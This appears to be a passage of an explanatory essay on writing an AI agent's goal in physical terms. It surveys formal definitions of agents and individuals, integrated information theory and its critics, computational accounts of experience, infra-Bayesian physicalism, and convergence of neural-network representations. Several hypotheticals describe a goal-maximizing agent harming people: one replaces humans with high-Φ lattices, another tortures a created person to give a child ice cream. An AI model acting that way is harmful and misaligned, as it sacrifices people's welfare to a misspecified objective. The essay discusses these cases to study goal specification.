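| 1/1,025 | 0.3% |

The last row applies if "life" takes ten more bits to describe than "indifference" and each extra bit halves the prior. Oesterheld suggests a prior like this but doesn't specify one, and the number of extra bits depends on the programming language. P(s | u) is also unsettled, because it requires a theory of rational choice and decision theorists disagree about which theory is right.

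The welfare of a structure in a history h is the sum of u(h) over all utility functions, each multiplied by its weight. The value of the whole history is

Σᵢ Σₛ Σᵤ P(u | s) × u(h)

where i runs over all time steps, s over all structures that exist at step i, and u over all utility functions. With even priors, the block contributes 0.76 at the step when it is placed. No rule decides which structures are agents. Oesterheld relies on meaningless structures giving nearly all their weight to constant utility functions, which make no difference to any choice.

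The sum counts overlapping structures separately, which is a serious problem. In a grid of 100 by 100 cells, only the 484 cells in and around the block can affect it within ten steps. Adding any selection of the other 9,516 cells to the block gives another structure with exactly the same weight for "life", because the extra cells make no difference to either goal. The formula therefore counts the block's supposed preference for life 2^9,516 times at a single time step. Oesterheld worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison of histories, and says this is hard to check because nobody can compute the formula.

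The method can also miss preferences. A trapped rabbit wants to get out but is doing little to escape. Whether the method detects that wish depends on whether the imagined chooser knew about the trap, which Oesterheld leaves open.

### Patterns that hold together

Other researchers identify individuals first and consider those individuals' goals later. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as autopoietic, or self-producing. A cell, for example, is a network of reactions that makes the molecules it needs to continue. Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, treats a glider in the same way, with applications of the Game of Life's rule in place of chemical reactions. On this account, the glider includes its border of dead grid cells. Most arrangements of the grid cells around that border destroy the glider, but it survives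 a few, sometimes changing direction.

Even very simple patterns can count as autopoietic. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports Beer's finding that blocks and blinkers also meet Maturana and Varela's conditions. Blinkers are rows of three live cells that switch between horizontal and vertical. The paper conjectures that every pattern that stays still, repeats or travels meets the conditions too.

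Beer and colleagues later used a glider's network of 352 processes to derive the limits of what it can survive. But they got the network by tracking a glider they had already identified, so the method doesn't find gliders in an unfamiliar grid. They also admit that the limits partly depend on the observer, because the limits would change if a glider that broke up and immediately re-formed counted as having survived. It is still unclear how to extend the method to continuous systems, such as reacting chemicals that diffuse through a liquid.

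Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, looks for a definition that applies to any pattern. Biehl takes agents to be entities that act, perceive and pursue goals, and starts with entities. The idea is that every part of an entity makes every other part more probable, as half a frog is much rarer than a whole one. An entity can extend over time, so a pattern x may include cells at several time steps. Its integration is

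min log₂ [P(x) / (P(x₁) × P(x₂) × …)]

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the parts of x, and the minimum is over all ways of dividing x into parts. If the result is positive, x is an entity.

Biehl's simplest example has two cells that each start as 0 or 1 with equal probability and never change. The pattern in which the first cell is 1 at steps 1 and 2 has a probability of 1/2. Its two parts also have probabilities of 1/2 each, which multiply to 1/4. The ratio of 1/2 to 1/4 is 2, so the integration is one bit and the pattern is an entity. A pattern made of both cells' values at step 1 has a probability of 1/4, the same as the product of its parts' probabilities. Its integration is zero, so the measure correctly does not count the two unrelated cells as one entity.

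But it also identifies too many entities. Over three time steps, each cell yields four: steps 1 and 2, steps 2 and 3, all three steps, and steps 1 and 3 without step 2. The last of these stops existing and then comes back. Biehl finds such cases counter-intuitive, and acknowledges that soap bubbles also count as entities. The calculation is also infeasible for anything large, since there are about 4.5 quadrillion ways to divide the 22 cells of a glider template at a single time step.

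Biehl then defines action and perception. An entity acts if another possible entity, in the same surroundings, does something different next. It perceives the differences in its surroundings that affect its future. In one of Biehl's examples, two identical entities in identical surroundings differ at the next step only by chance, and this still counts as an action. Biehl doesn't define what it is to pursue a goal, so the thesis defines entities that act and perceive but gives no test for agents.

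Tracking an individual through time is a separate problem. Biehl's note *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory* explains why the Game of Life can't be described as two interacting systems, a glider and its surroundings. A grid can contain two gliders, one of which looks exactly as the other will look 17 steps later, in the place where the other will be. A fixed rule for reading the glider's state off the grid would then give two answers. This doesn't matter for counting gliders, but a goal about how long each glider lasts requires telling them apart.

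The most recent proposal, Doubrovinski's *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026), addresses this by tracing an individual through a chain of regions, one for each time step. It takes only a few bits of extra information to work out each region's contents from those of the one before, or the reverse. But a very simple pattern takes so few bits to describe that a chain meeting this condition can lead from it into empty space. The proposal therefore also requires that altering the earlier region would change the later one. This also separates exact copies, since altering one copy needn't affect the other. Doubrovinski proves that neither kind of evidence is sufficient alone.

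The theory can follow individuals that divide. Under the parity rule, a cell becomes live if an odd number of its four neighbours are live. Doubrovinski proves that a square parent with sides of q cells splits into four separate individuals by step q. But this rule copies any pattern, so a patch of random noise has four offspring, as an intricate machine would. Treating the two alike may be right for a theory of individuals, but it would be a poor basis for a goal about organisms.

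### Where an individual ends

If we know which variables describe a system, we can ask how well it predicts its own future. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, divide the world into a system and its environment and calculate two quantities:

- **Autonomy** is the number of bits that the system's present state provides about its next state.
- **Non-closure** is the number of further bits that the environment provides about the system's next state.

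An individual should have high autonomy and low non-closure. But Krakauer and colleagues show that adding more of the world to a system never lowers its autonomy. They suggest enlarging the system until its autonomy stops rising.

In Biehl's example of two unchanging cells, each cell has one bit of autonomy and the pair has two, although the cells are unrelated. By the same reasoning, a frog and a distant rock together have more autonomy than the frog alone. To avoid this, one could also require each addition to reduce non-closure. A single unchanging cell already has zero non-closure, so the two cells would stay separate, but every unchanging cell would then be an individual by itself.

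Krakauer and colleagues leave the choice of variables and timescale open, and say that telling living things from other physical phenomena also requires some mechanism of self-preservation. The search is also hard because there are so many candidates. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* (2023) notes that n variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which is about 10^30 for a hundred cells.

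The version by Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) distinguishes organismal, colonial and driven individuals, which differ in how much they depend on their environment and on inherited information. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (2025) considers groups of species as candidates, and some of them qualify as individuals. Krakauer and colleagues would welcome this, since they expect to discover individuals that biologists have overlooked, but for someone who wants to count organisms, a group of species is a false positive.

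The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed in 2013 that living things have Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that once you know the blanket's state, knowing the state of the inside gives you no more information about the outside. Friston simulated 128 interacting particles and recorded which ones had recently been close together. He took the eight most interconnected particles as the inside of an organism, and the particles that interacted with those eight as its blanket.

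Biehl points out that the number eight is arbitrary and that the method always finds exactly one candidate. It would find one even among sparsely scattered particles, and only one where there were many organisms. The method also has no criterion for whether candidates at successive moments are the same individual. The "organism" could jump across the simulation if one cluster loosened while another tightened.

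The algorithm in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) is more flexible. It learns to label each microscopic element as part of an object, its boundary or the environment, so nobody has to draw the boundaries by hand. But it looks for macroscopic objects of every kind, and someone would still have to say which ones are organisms.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that an agent usually has no single boundary. If a person uses a stick, for example, one could reasonably include the stick in the agent or leave it out. The paper adds that important quantities, such as which policy is best for an agent, can depend on where the boundary is. This ambiguity doesn't affect a count of people, but it does affect whether a goal of not injuring them forbids breaking the stick.

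### Information that keeps a system going

A frog does more than persist, and a good formula should distinguish it from a rock. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, do this by measuring how much a system depends on information about its surroundings to keep existing. They call such information semantic. To test for it, one scrambles the correlations between systems and their surroundings and checks whether the systems become less likely to survive.

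Swapping rocks between fields makes them no more likely to crumble within a year. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean is about as likely to last another hour. But birds that remember where they hid food are more likely to die if someone moves them to another part of the forest. So the birds have semantic information, while the rocks and hurricanes have very little.

In a small simulation, food lies in one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle knows which. That knowledge is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information. But the agent can eat immediately if the food is in any of the three middle places, so it doesn't need to tell those apart, and only 1.37 bits help it survive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information. One could then find agents by searching for the boundaries and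 timescales that maximize it, but they leave that search to future work. *Viability Space Decomposition* (2026), a more recent study of survival, also takes the division into agents and environment as given.

The measure requires a viability function, which says how well a system is maintaining its existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert emphasize that the scientist chooses this function. They mostly use low entropy, because a living thing must stay within a tiny fraction of its possible states. But they note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could turn from one into the other without losing viability. Low entropy is also a poor measure of viability for some agents. A robot with a flat battery doesn't fall apart, so by this standard it may gain nothing from knowing the way to its charger.

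An alternative function is the probability that the system remains in a viable state, but then someone has to specify which states are viable. For *E. coli*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that only about one in 2^46,000,000 arrangements of its atoms is a living bacterium, and they call identifying those arrangements "an incredibly challenging problem". Tegmark's goal about the share of matter in the form of *E. coli* would have to pick out the same arrangements. The alternative function therefore requires the definition we hoped the formula would provide.

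The measure probably has false negatives too. A dormant seed uses little information about its surroundings, and moving it to a similar patch of soil for a month would make little difference, so over that timescale it would score much like a rock. A longer timescale would include its germination, but no single timescale suits both seeds and bacteria.

### Aspens, ants and viruses

Biologists don't agree on what to count either. *Forms of life* (2025) quotes the philosopher Thomas Pradeu, who describes a biological individual as a countable, cohesive and fairly well-delineated unit in the living world. It also quotes Peter Godfrey-Smith, for whom an organism is a system of diverse parts that work together to maintain its structure, using energy and other resources from outside. Both descriptions fit a dog, but other forms of life give different totals depending on the criterion:

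| What there is | Count by genetic origin | Count by self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| An aspen grove with 47,000 trunks on shared roots | 1 | 1, or up to 47,000 if trunks that could survive alone count separately |
| A colony of 10,000 ants | 10,000 | 1, if the ants can't last without the colony |
| A lichen, made up of a fungus and algae | At least 2 | 1 |
| A virus particle outside a cell | 1 | 0 |

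Body plan is another criterion for counting animals. Siphonophores, such as the Portuguese man-of-war, each grow from a single egg and survive as a whole, but they consist of many units built like separate animals. Some units only catch prey, while others only digest it or reproduce. A siphonophore is therefore many animals by body plan, but one by the other criteria.

The formulas don't settle these cases. A virus particle outside a cell is largely inert, so it would have almost no semantic information. Inside a cell, the active virus consists mostly of parts the host made, and Krakauer and colleagues suggest it is one small part of a composite individual. In a lichen, Biehl's measure could count the fungus, the algae and the two together as three overlapping entities.

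Krakauer and colleagues accept such overlaps. They want a theory in which individuality comes in degrees and individuals can contain other individuals, as an ant colony contains ants and an ant contains cells. This makes sense in biology but is awkward for a goal that awards a point for each individual. A human body contains roughly 30 trillion human cells. If each cell counted for a point, a person would be worth about as much as 30 litres of dense bacterial culture, and the person as a whole would add only one point.

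Whoever writes the goal therefore has to choose a level, a criterion and a rule for overlaps, and the right choice depends on what the count is for. Someone who wants to preserve genetic diversity should count the aspen grove once, while someone who cares about birds' nesting sites should count each trunk.

For dogs and people, the criteria nearly always agree. An author could list the exceptions by hand, such as identical twins, who come from a single fertilized egg but are plainly two people. But most living things are plants and microbes, for which the criteria often disagree, so a goal about organisms in general would require an author to decide many more cases.

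## Finding experiences in a physical model

Many people who want to protect organisms care mostly about those that can suffer or enjoy their lives. To write that concern into a physical goal, an author could measure how strongly a system's parts affect one another, or list the computations that count as experiences regardless of what physical system runs them. A waking human brain can count as conscious under both approaches, but many machines count as conscious under only one.

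### Integrated information, step by step

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, is the most detailed physical measure of experience. According to *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood* (2026), it grew out of the idea that every experience is a single whole and one of a vast range of possible experiences. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues set out the current version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022). They describe a system as a set of units that change state in steps, and specify, for each possible present state, the probability of each next state.

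Take two units, A and B, each either on or off. At every step, A copies B and B copies A. At the moment, A is on and B is off.

1. **Information.** The present state guarantees that A will be off and B on at the next step. If the present state were random, that outcome would have a probability of 1/4. An outcome whose probability rises from q to p scores p × log₂(p/q), which here is 1 × log₂ 4, or 2. The same calculation for the previous step also gives 2.
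2. **Integration.** Now replace the signals between the units with random noise. The probability of the outcome falls from 1 to 1/4, so the pair loses all 2 units of information. This loss is called φ. If A stopped copying B, there would be a way to divide the pair that made no difference, and φ would be 0. In larger systems, one looks for the weakest division, allowing for the number of connections it could affect.
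3. **Exclusion.** Overlapping systems can't all be conscious, so only the one with the highest φ counts. In a network of three units that Albantakis and colleagues analyse, one unit alone has a φ of 0.06, a pair has 0.17 and all three have 0.13. Only the pair qualifies.
4. **Structure.** Finally, one lists what each part of the winning system causes. In the copying pair, A's state reveals what B was one step ago and fixes what B will be next. This link is worth 1, and so is the matching link for B. Links that involve the same unit in the same state add further value. Here each link has its cause and its effect in the same unit, which adds 1 for each. The total is 4, and this total is called Φ.

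Albantakis and colleagues propose that an experience is identical to this structure of causes and effects, and that Φ measures how much experience there is. Φ depends heavily on how the units connect. Six slightly noisy units that copy one another around a ring have a Φ of 7.65. Six units in a lattice with more varied connections have a Φ of 6,747, because their causes and effects overlap in more than 600,000 ways.

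A goal could be written as the sum of Φ over every conscious system and every moment. This sum depends only on the probabilities of transitions between states, so it is closer to basic physics than a count of organisms. But it assumes separate units that update in steps, which is not how quantum field theory describes the world. The exclusion rule also requires comparing every set of units at every scale, from atoms to brain regions, which nobody can do for a brain.

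As Tegmark pointed out, a large amount of consciousness could be a large amount of suffering. A goal that targets pain would have to specify which structures are painful. By 2022, supporters of the theory had proposed a structure for how space feels and were working on time and objects.

The sum would also favour one large system over many small ones. A system of n units can have at most 2ⁿ − 1 causal links, and any group of links might overlap. That allows about 9 × 10^18 overlaps for six units and 1.7 × 10^38 for seven. An agent that maximized total Φ would therefore have a reason to combine its materials into one huge lattice instead of supporting billions of separate people, if it could keep the lattice from splitting into smaller systems.

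### Grids of logic gates

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* that very simple devices would be more conscious than people if integrated information theory were true. He uses a simplified version of Φ, the theory's measure of consciousness. He divides a system into two halves, randomizes the inputs from one half, and measures how unpredictable this makes the other half. He then does the same in the other direction and adds the results. Φ is roughly this sum for the division where the halves affect each other least.

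Aaronson's device multiplies a list of n numbers by a fixed table of numbers, much as a DVD player does when it corrects errors. Every large group of outputs depends on every large group of inputs, so the device can't be split into independent parts. If each number can take p values, Φ is (n/2) × log₂ p, which is half the information the device holds. With about 10^14 numbers, which Aaronson thinks existing computers could handle, Φ would exceed any plausible figure for a human brain, even though the device only multiplies.

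Aaronson's original device had no definite Φ, because every division tied for weakest and the definition had no rule for choosing among them. He fixed this by repeating half of the rows in the table, which gave the device a definite and very large Φ even though it made the device less integrated.

Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi agreed that a large network of XOR gates would be conscious if each large part had many connections to the rest. (An XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.) Tononi added that even a flat square grid of these gates would be conscious. A grid of n gates has a Φ of about √n, because a cut down the middle crosses about √n connections. A grid of a million gates would therefore have a Φ of about 1,000.

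Pruss (2024) points out in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory* that the grid's Φ can be just as large when every gate outputs 0 and nothing ever changes. Albantakis and colleagues accept this kind of result too, and suggest that a system in which nothing happens might have an experience of "pure presence".

Aaronson thinks that agreement with common sense about clear cases is basically the only test available for a theory of consciousness. The scientist Virgil Griffith replied that Lord Kelvin's contemporaries would likewise have found it strange that even the coldest thing they had ever touched contained a lot of heat. In *Integrated Information Theory: Virgil Griffith opines*, Aaronson answers that he objects to grids having vastly more consciousness than we do, and that he never objected to their having a little.

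Someone writing a goal can't leave that dispute open the way philosophers can. An agent that maximized Φ would have no reason to keep people if the same atoms could make a lattice with higher Φ. If the theory is wrong, the agent would fill the universe with inactive circuits that experience nothing.

### Evidence for and against the measure

Adrien Doerig and colleagues also objected, in *The Unfolding Argument* (2019), that no experiment on behaviour could confirm the theory's conclusions. A recurrent network, in which signals travel in loops, can have a high Φ. But one can build a second network with a separate layer of units for each step of the first, so that signals travel only forwards. This network produces the same outputs from the same inputs, and its Φ is zero.

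Researchers learn what people experience from what those people say and do. The two networks would say and do the same things, so reports could never show that one was conscious and the other wasn't. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories of this type are either false or untestable.

Albantakis and colleagues grant the premise and accept that systems that behave the same way can differ in experience. They describe three small circuits that count eight coins and then open a gate. All three behave identically and pass through matching sequences of internal states. One has a Φ of 21.01, another has 3.64, and the third splits into two systems, each with very little Φ. On their view, a digital computer could do everything a conscious human does and still experience nothing, or nothing much like what we experience.

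One can defend the theory by testing it on human brains, where we have good reason to trust reports, and extrapolating from there. Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel (2021) argued that the same problem affects many theories that predict experience from a system's internal workings. Neither reply would help the goal's author check what the theory implies about a machine. If an agent replaced people with forward-only copies, or the reverse, nobody's testimony would reveal a mistake.

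The largest test on human brains compared integrated information theory with global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely through a network that includes the prefrontal cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions beforehand. The Cogitate Consortium, which published the results in *Nature* in 2025, showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while recording their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or electrodes inside the skull.

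Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronized for as long as an image was visible. Some of these areas did stay active, but the researchers didn't find the lasting synchronization. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and another when it vanished. The second burst was mostly missing, and the prefrontal cortex carried little information about some features that people could plainly see.

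The results count against important parts of both theories. They provide much less evidence about grids of gates, because nobody calculated Φ for a brain. The experiment tested predictions about where and when brain activity would occur, and a theory could get those predictions right and still be wrong about every machine.

### How a rock can run any program

Those who think that experience is computation would ignore the wiring and ask what program a system runs. Putnam's argument about octopuses supported this approach, since one machine table could describe pain in creatures with very different brains. But Putnam later argued that almost any object satisfies almost any such table. Shagrir's *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* traces this later argument to a 1988 book by Putnam, and notes that John Searle similarly claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor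 WordStar.

Here is how the argument works for a program with three states. The program goes from calm to alarmed to hurting, then back to calm. Now watch a rock for six seconds. Light and heat keep disturbing its atoms, so its microstate is different each second. Call these microstates r₁ to r₆ and label them as follows:

| Second | State of the rock | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r₁ | calm |
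| 2 | r₂ | alarmed |
| 3 | r₃ | hurting |
| 4 | r₄ | calm |
| 5 | r₅ | alarmed |
| 6 | r₆ | hurting |

If we define "calm" as "r₁ or r₄", "alarmed" as "r₂ or r₅" and "hurting" as "r₃ or r₆", the rock goes through the program's states in the right order. With other labels, the same rock would run a program for joy. A goal that allowed such labels would be useless. The rock would run the pain program whatever an agent did, so an agent that wanted less pain would have no reason to prefer one future to another.

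Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that a system runs a program only if it goes through a suitable sequence of states and *would* also have done the right thing in other circumstances. Suppose the program becomes alarmed if a sensor detects damage, and otherwise stays calm. The table doesn't include what the rock would have done without the damage, so it doesn't show that the rock runs this program.

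That condition isn't enough for programs without inputs. A rock with a reliable clock attached can run the original three-state program, because the clock would go from 1 to 2 to 3 whatever else happened. Chalmers therefore adds a condition on internal structure. A realistic program's states have many components, like the bits in a computer's memory. Each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the program requires. A rock is very unlikely to meet this second condition for a program as complex as a simulated brain.

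Another reply is that the labels do all the work. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* observes that the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on could "run" any program in the same way, since each number could stand for one step. To write the labels for a million steps, someone would have to work out all million steps first. For a laptop, by contrast, one short rule that links voltages to bits covers any number of steps. An author could therefore accept only labels that are much simpler than the computation. (Researchers who look for algorithms inside neural networks need some limit of this kind too.)

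These conditions rule out rocks, but Shagrir argues that a single system could still run several programs at once, each sufficient for a mind. Whoever writes the goal would have to decide whether to count one mind or several.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues against appealing to what a system would have done. He claims that over a limited period, any open system goes through the same sequence of states as a program that runs on known inputs. Suppose a robot is in pain for a minute, and engineers remove every circuit it doesn't use during that minute. The remaining circuits do exactly what they did before, but by Chalmers's standard the robot no longer runs the program. It is hard to believe that removing idle circuits could end the pain.

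Integrated information theory faces the same difficulty. In one of Albantakis and colleagues' five-unit networks, Φ is 10.79 when one unit is on and somewhat higher when it is off. If that unit is stuck off, Φ drops to 3.31. So under the theory, a unit that stays off throughout contributes to an experience if it is idle but not if it is broken.

The two approaches differ most over simulated people. A digital computer that simulated a human brain in enough detail would meet Chalmers's conditions, but Albantakis and colleagues would expect it to have little or no experience like ours. A motionless grid of XOR gates could have an enormous Φ even though it runs only a trivial program. An agent whose goal was based on one approach might dismantle the systems that matter most under the other.

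If a goal identifies pain by a computation, what an agent does to pursue that goal depends on how detailed the specified computation is. If anything with the right three states and a damage sensor counts as capable of pain, an agent that wanted less pain could spend its effort dismantling toys. Requiring a program as detailed as a human brain would exclude toys, but it would also exclude octopuses.

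### A formal account of which programs the universe runs

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel try to define mathematically which programs a universe runs, and to attach value to those programs instead of to physical states. Their theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, which AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) describes as a way to study agents whose hypotheses may not include the true environment. An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of probability distributions and plans for the worst of them.

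The basic idea is that the universe runs a program if something physical depends on the program's output. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses the example of 7 × 9. If the universe doesn't run this calculation, then nobody has worked it out, typed it into a calculator or arranged 63 objects in seven rows of nine, and nothing physical can depend on whether the answer is 63.

Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform turns this into numbers. It takes an agent's beliefs about physics and about the outputs of programs, and returns beliefs about which programs are running. Suppose a program prints 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. If it prints 1, a lamp will be on with a probability of 0.9. If it prints 0, the probability is 0.2. The probability that the program isn't running is then at most

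1 − (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.3

so it is running with a probability of at least 0.7. A rock that would behave the same way whatever the program printed gives no reason to think that the program is running.

Whether the theory treats a program as running depends partly on what the agent already knows. If the agent is certain of the program's output, the theory treats the program as running, much as one might say that the universe is always running 2 + 2. Kosoy and Appel leave open whether there is an objective fact about which programs run. They suggest that there may be, because an agent that learns an output is itself a physical thing that now depends on that output.

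To write a goal about diamonds, a designer chooses a theory of physics that defines "diamond". A history that contains diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the programs that calculate it. The agent can replace its own theory of physics without losing the goal, because the value is attached to the programs. But a computer that simulated a world full of diamonds could also satisfy the agent. That is a defect for anyone who wants real diamonds, though people who think experience is computation would want simulated experiences to count. They would still have to supply the programs. Kosoy and Appel imagine basing a goal on the theory of people implicit in our brains, which nobody has written down.

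The theory also treats two runs of exactly the same program as no better or worse than one. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* defends a weaker version of this assumption with an example. If a computer simulates a person being tortured and checks every step by doing it twice, it seems odd to say that the checking makes the torture twice as bad, or that wider wires would make it worse. An agent that counted every copy could fill the universe with one pleasant program, whereas an agent that ignored copies would have to run different programs and might move on to less pleasant ones once it had used up the best.

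### Why the theory can't count suffering as bad

Kosoy and Appel's original theory includes a monotonicity principle, which says that a universe that runs more programs can never be worse than one that runs fewer, apart from differences in what the programs output. If an agent cares only about seeing a red room or a green room, seeing neither must be the worst case and seeing both the best, even if the agent hates green. The principle also implies that destroying everything that matters is always the worst outcome and that adding a separate world can never do harm.

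The principle arises because the bridge transform can show that a program is running but never that it isn't. A closer look at the world might always reveal small details that depend on the program. An agent that plans for the worst therefore assumes that anything bad may already be happening undetected.

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* describes a hypothetical agent that can give a child an ice cream only by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. The agent goes ahead because it assumes that the insides of quarks already contain countless copies of this torture, so one more makes almost no difference. The ice cream still makes a difference, because the agent doesn't assume that quarks contain copies of the child enjoying it, which would be good news.

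A reply to that essay notes that the principle follows only if the agent allows for anything to be simulated anywhere. Kosoy and Appel made that assumption because it keeps the mathematics consistent when an agent moves to a more detailed model of the world. They also argue that an agent that adopted human values in this form would usually do nearly what people want, since resources spent on bad lives are not available for good ones. That seems a weak safeguard for a goal about suffering, because the agent would have no reason to avoid suffering that was a by-product of something useful.

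*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the requirement by using a different bridge transform, which starts from the possibilities in which the fewest programs are running. Pain could then count as bad. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change but expected it to interfere with learning, because conclusions might no longer carry over when the agent refined its model.

### Choosing what counts as experience

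All these proposals assume there is a right answer about which systems have experiences. In *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (2014), an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik denies this for many systems. Tomasik doesn't claim that nobody feels anything. The essay compares "consciousness" to "élan vital", the special force that supposedly distinguished living things from nonliving ones. Biologists stopped using that term because they could describe what organisms do more precisely without it.

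One example is the question of whether insects feel pain. Biologists have compiled lists of ways animals respond to injury, and they usually treat these responses as evidence of a hidden feeling that is either present or absent. Tomasik thinks the word "pain" refers to the responses themselves, and above all to the processing behind them. In his view, once we know which of these an insect has, there is no further fact to discover, and we can only decide how much to care about what we have found.

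If that is right, a goal about pain has to include weights that physics can't supply. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons and a human about 86 billion. If every creature in pain counts equally, one human matters as much as one fly. If pain counts in proportion to the number of neurons, one human matters as much as 860,000 flies, and if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number, as much as about 930. All three rules are easy to write, but a powerful agent would treat insects very differently depending on which one it was given.

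*Consciousness Realism* rejects this picture, arguing that no outside observer's interpretation can change what torture is like for the person being tortured. This is very plausible for people, and Tomasik agrees that the brains of conscious and unconscious people differ in clear ways. It is less obvious that the answer must be equally definite for a fly, a grid of gates or a program running on a laptop.

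The disagreement affects what a goal's author could learn. If realists are right, the weights in the goal can be mistaken, and the author might be able to correct them with a better theory of consciousness. On Tomasik's view, even an agent that knew the position of every particle in a fly couldn't tell the author how much the fly's pain should count.

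## Whether different learners form the same kinds

Someone who can't define diamond or pain in terms of particles could still point to the concept inside a trained AI, if the AI has formed it. Researchers can now look inside dozens of neural networks and compare what they have learned, so we can test whether different learners form the same kinds as well as using thought experiments.

### Neighbours among pictures and captions

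A neural network converts each input into a long list of numbers, which researchers call its representation of that input. Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether inputs with similar representations in one also have similar representations in the other. They can't meaningfully compare the lists number by number, because the lists may differ in length and the tenth number may not mean the same thing in both.

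Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked this about vision models and language models. They used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten pictures that a vision model placed nearest to it and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption. They then counted how many of the ten pictures had their captions on the second list.

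The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. Huh and colleagues conclude that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they call the platonic representation, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. They expect convergence because few representations suit many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to produce simple solutions.

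They also have a mathematical argument for an idealized world. Suppose that pictures and words are each a one-to-one code for the same events. Some common training methods make a network place a and b close together to the extent that they occur together more often than chance, which is

log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If diamonds appear in 1% of scenes, rings in 2% and both in 0.5%, the ratio in brackets is 25. Translating each scene into words by a one-to-one code would not change how often things occur together, so a network trained on the text would learn the same similarities as one trained on the images. But real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and some ideas, such as a belief in free speech, are hard to photograph. Huh and colleagues accept that such gaps may limit convergence.

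The agreement they found was also modest, with a score of only 0.16 out of a possible 1. On average, fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Chance would give a score of about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain.

### Broad categories and fine distinctions

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Larger networks represent each picture with a longer list of numbers, and long lists match by accident when too few pictures are compared. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report only the best-matching pair. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions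 so that they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the scores, and counted only the similarity above what shuffling produced.

Gröger and colleagues did this for 204 pairs of vision and language models. One measure, centered kernel alignment, compares the whole layout of the two representations. After the correction, its correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They infer that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart things are.

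The correction may have caused part of that fall. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the score of the best-matching layers can reverse a trend without any change in the networks. In one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. When they chose the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its direction. It is therefore still unclear whether overall layouts converge.

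A more serious problem for someone writing a goal is how coarse the agreement is. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be some other vehicle, simply because the collection contains nothing closer. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured what happens as the collection grows:

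| Size of collection | Overlap of the ten nearest | Overlap of the single nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 13.5% | 5.8% |
| 15 million | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The overlap did not shrink when the comparison used the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. Shi and colleagues point out that the ten nearest items in a larger collection are closer to the original, so the test becomes stricter and the fall in overlap is at least partly an effect of the collection's size. But the overlap fell far less for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models under the same ten-item test, so seeing and reading seem to produce different fine distinctions.

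Koepke and colleagues found that six language models ordered the similarities among items of the same category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, so these distinctions aren't just noise. Vision models also agreed well with one another. Longer captions brought the two groups closer, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that the recent ones were better at reasoning but were no longer getting closer to vision models.

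There is good evidence that vision and language models share broad categories, but the hard choices in writing a goal are mostly about where those categories end. The goal's author needs to know whether the agent's "diamond" includes laboratory-grown stones, or whether its "person" includes chimpanzees. Two networks can both group gemstones together and still classify such cases differently.

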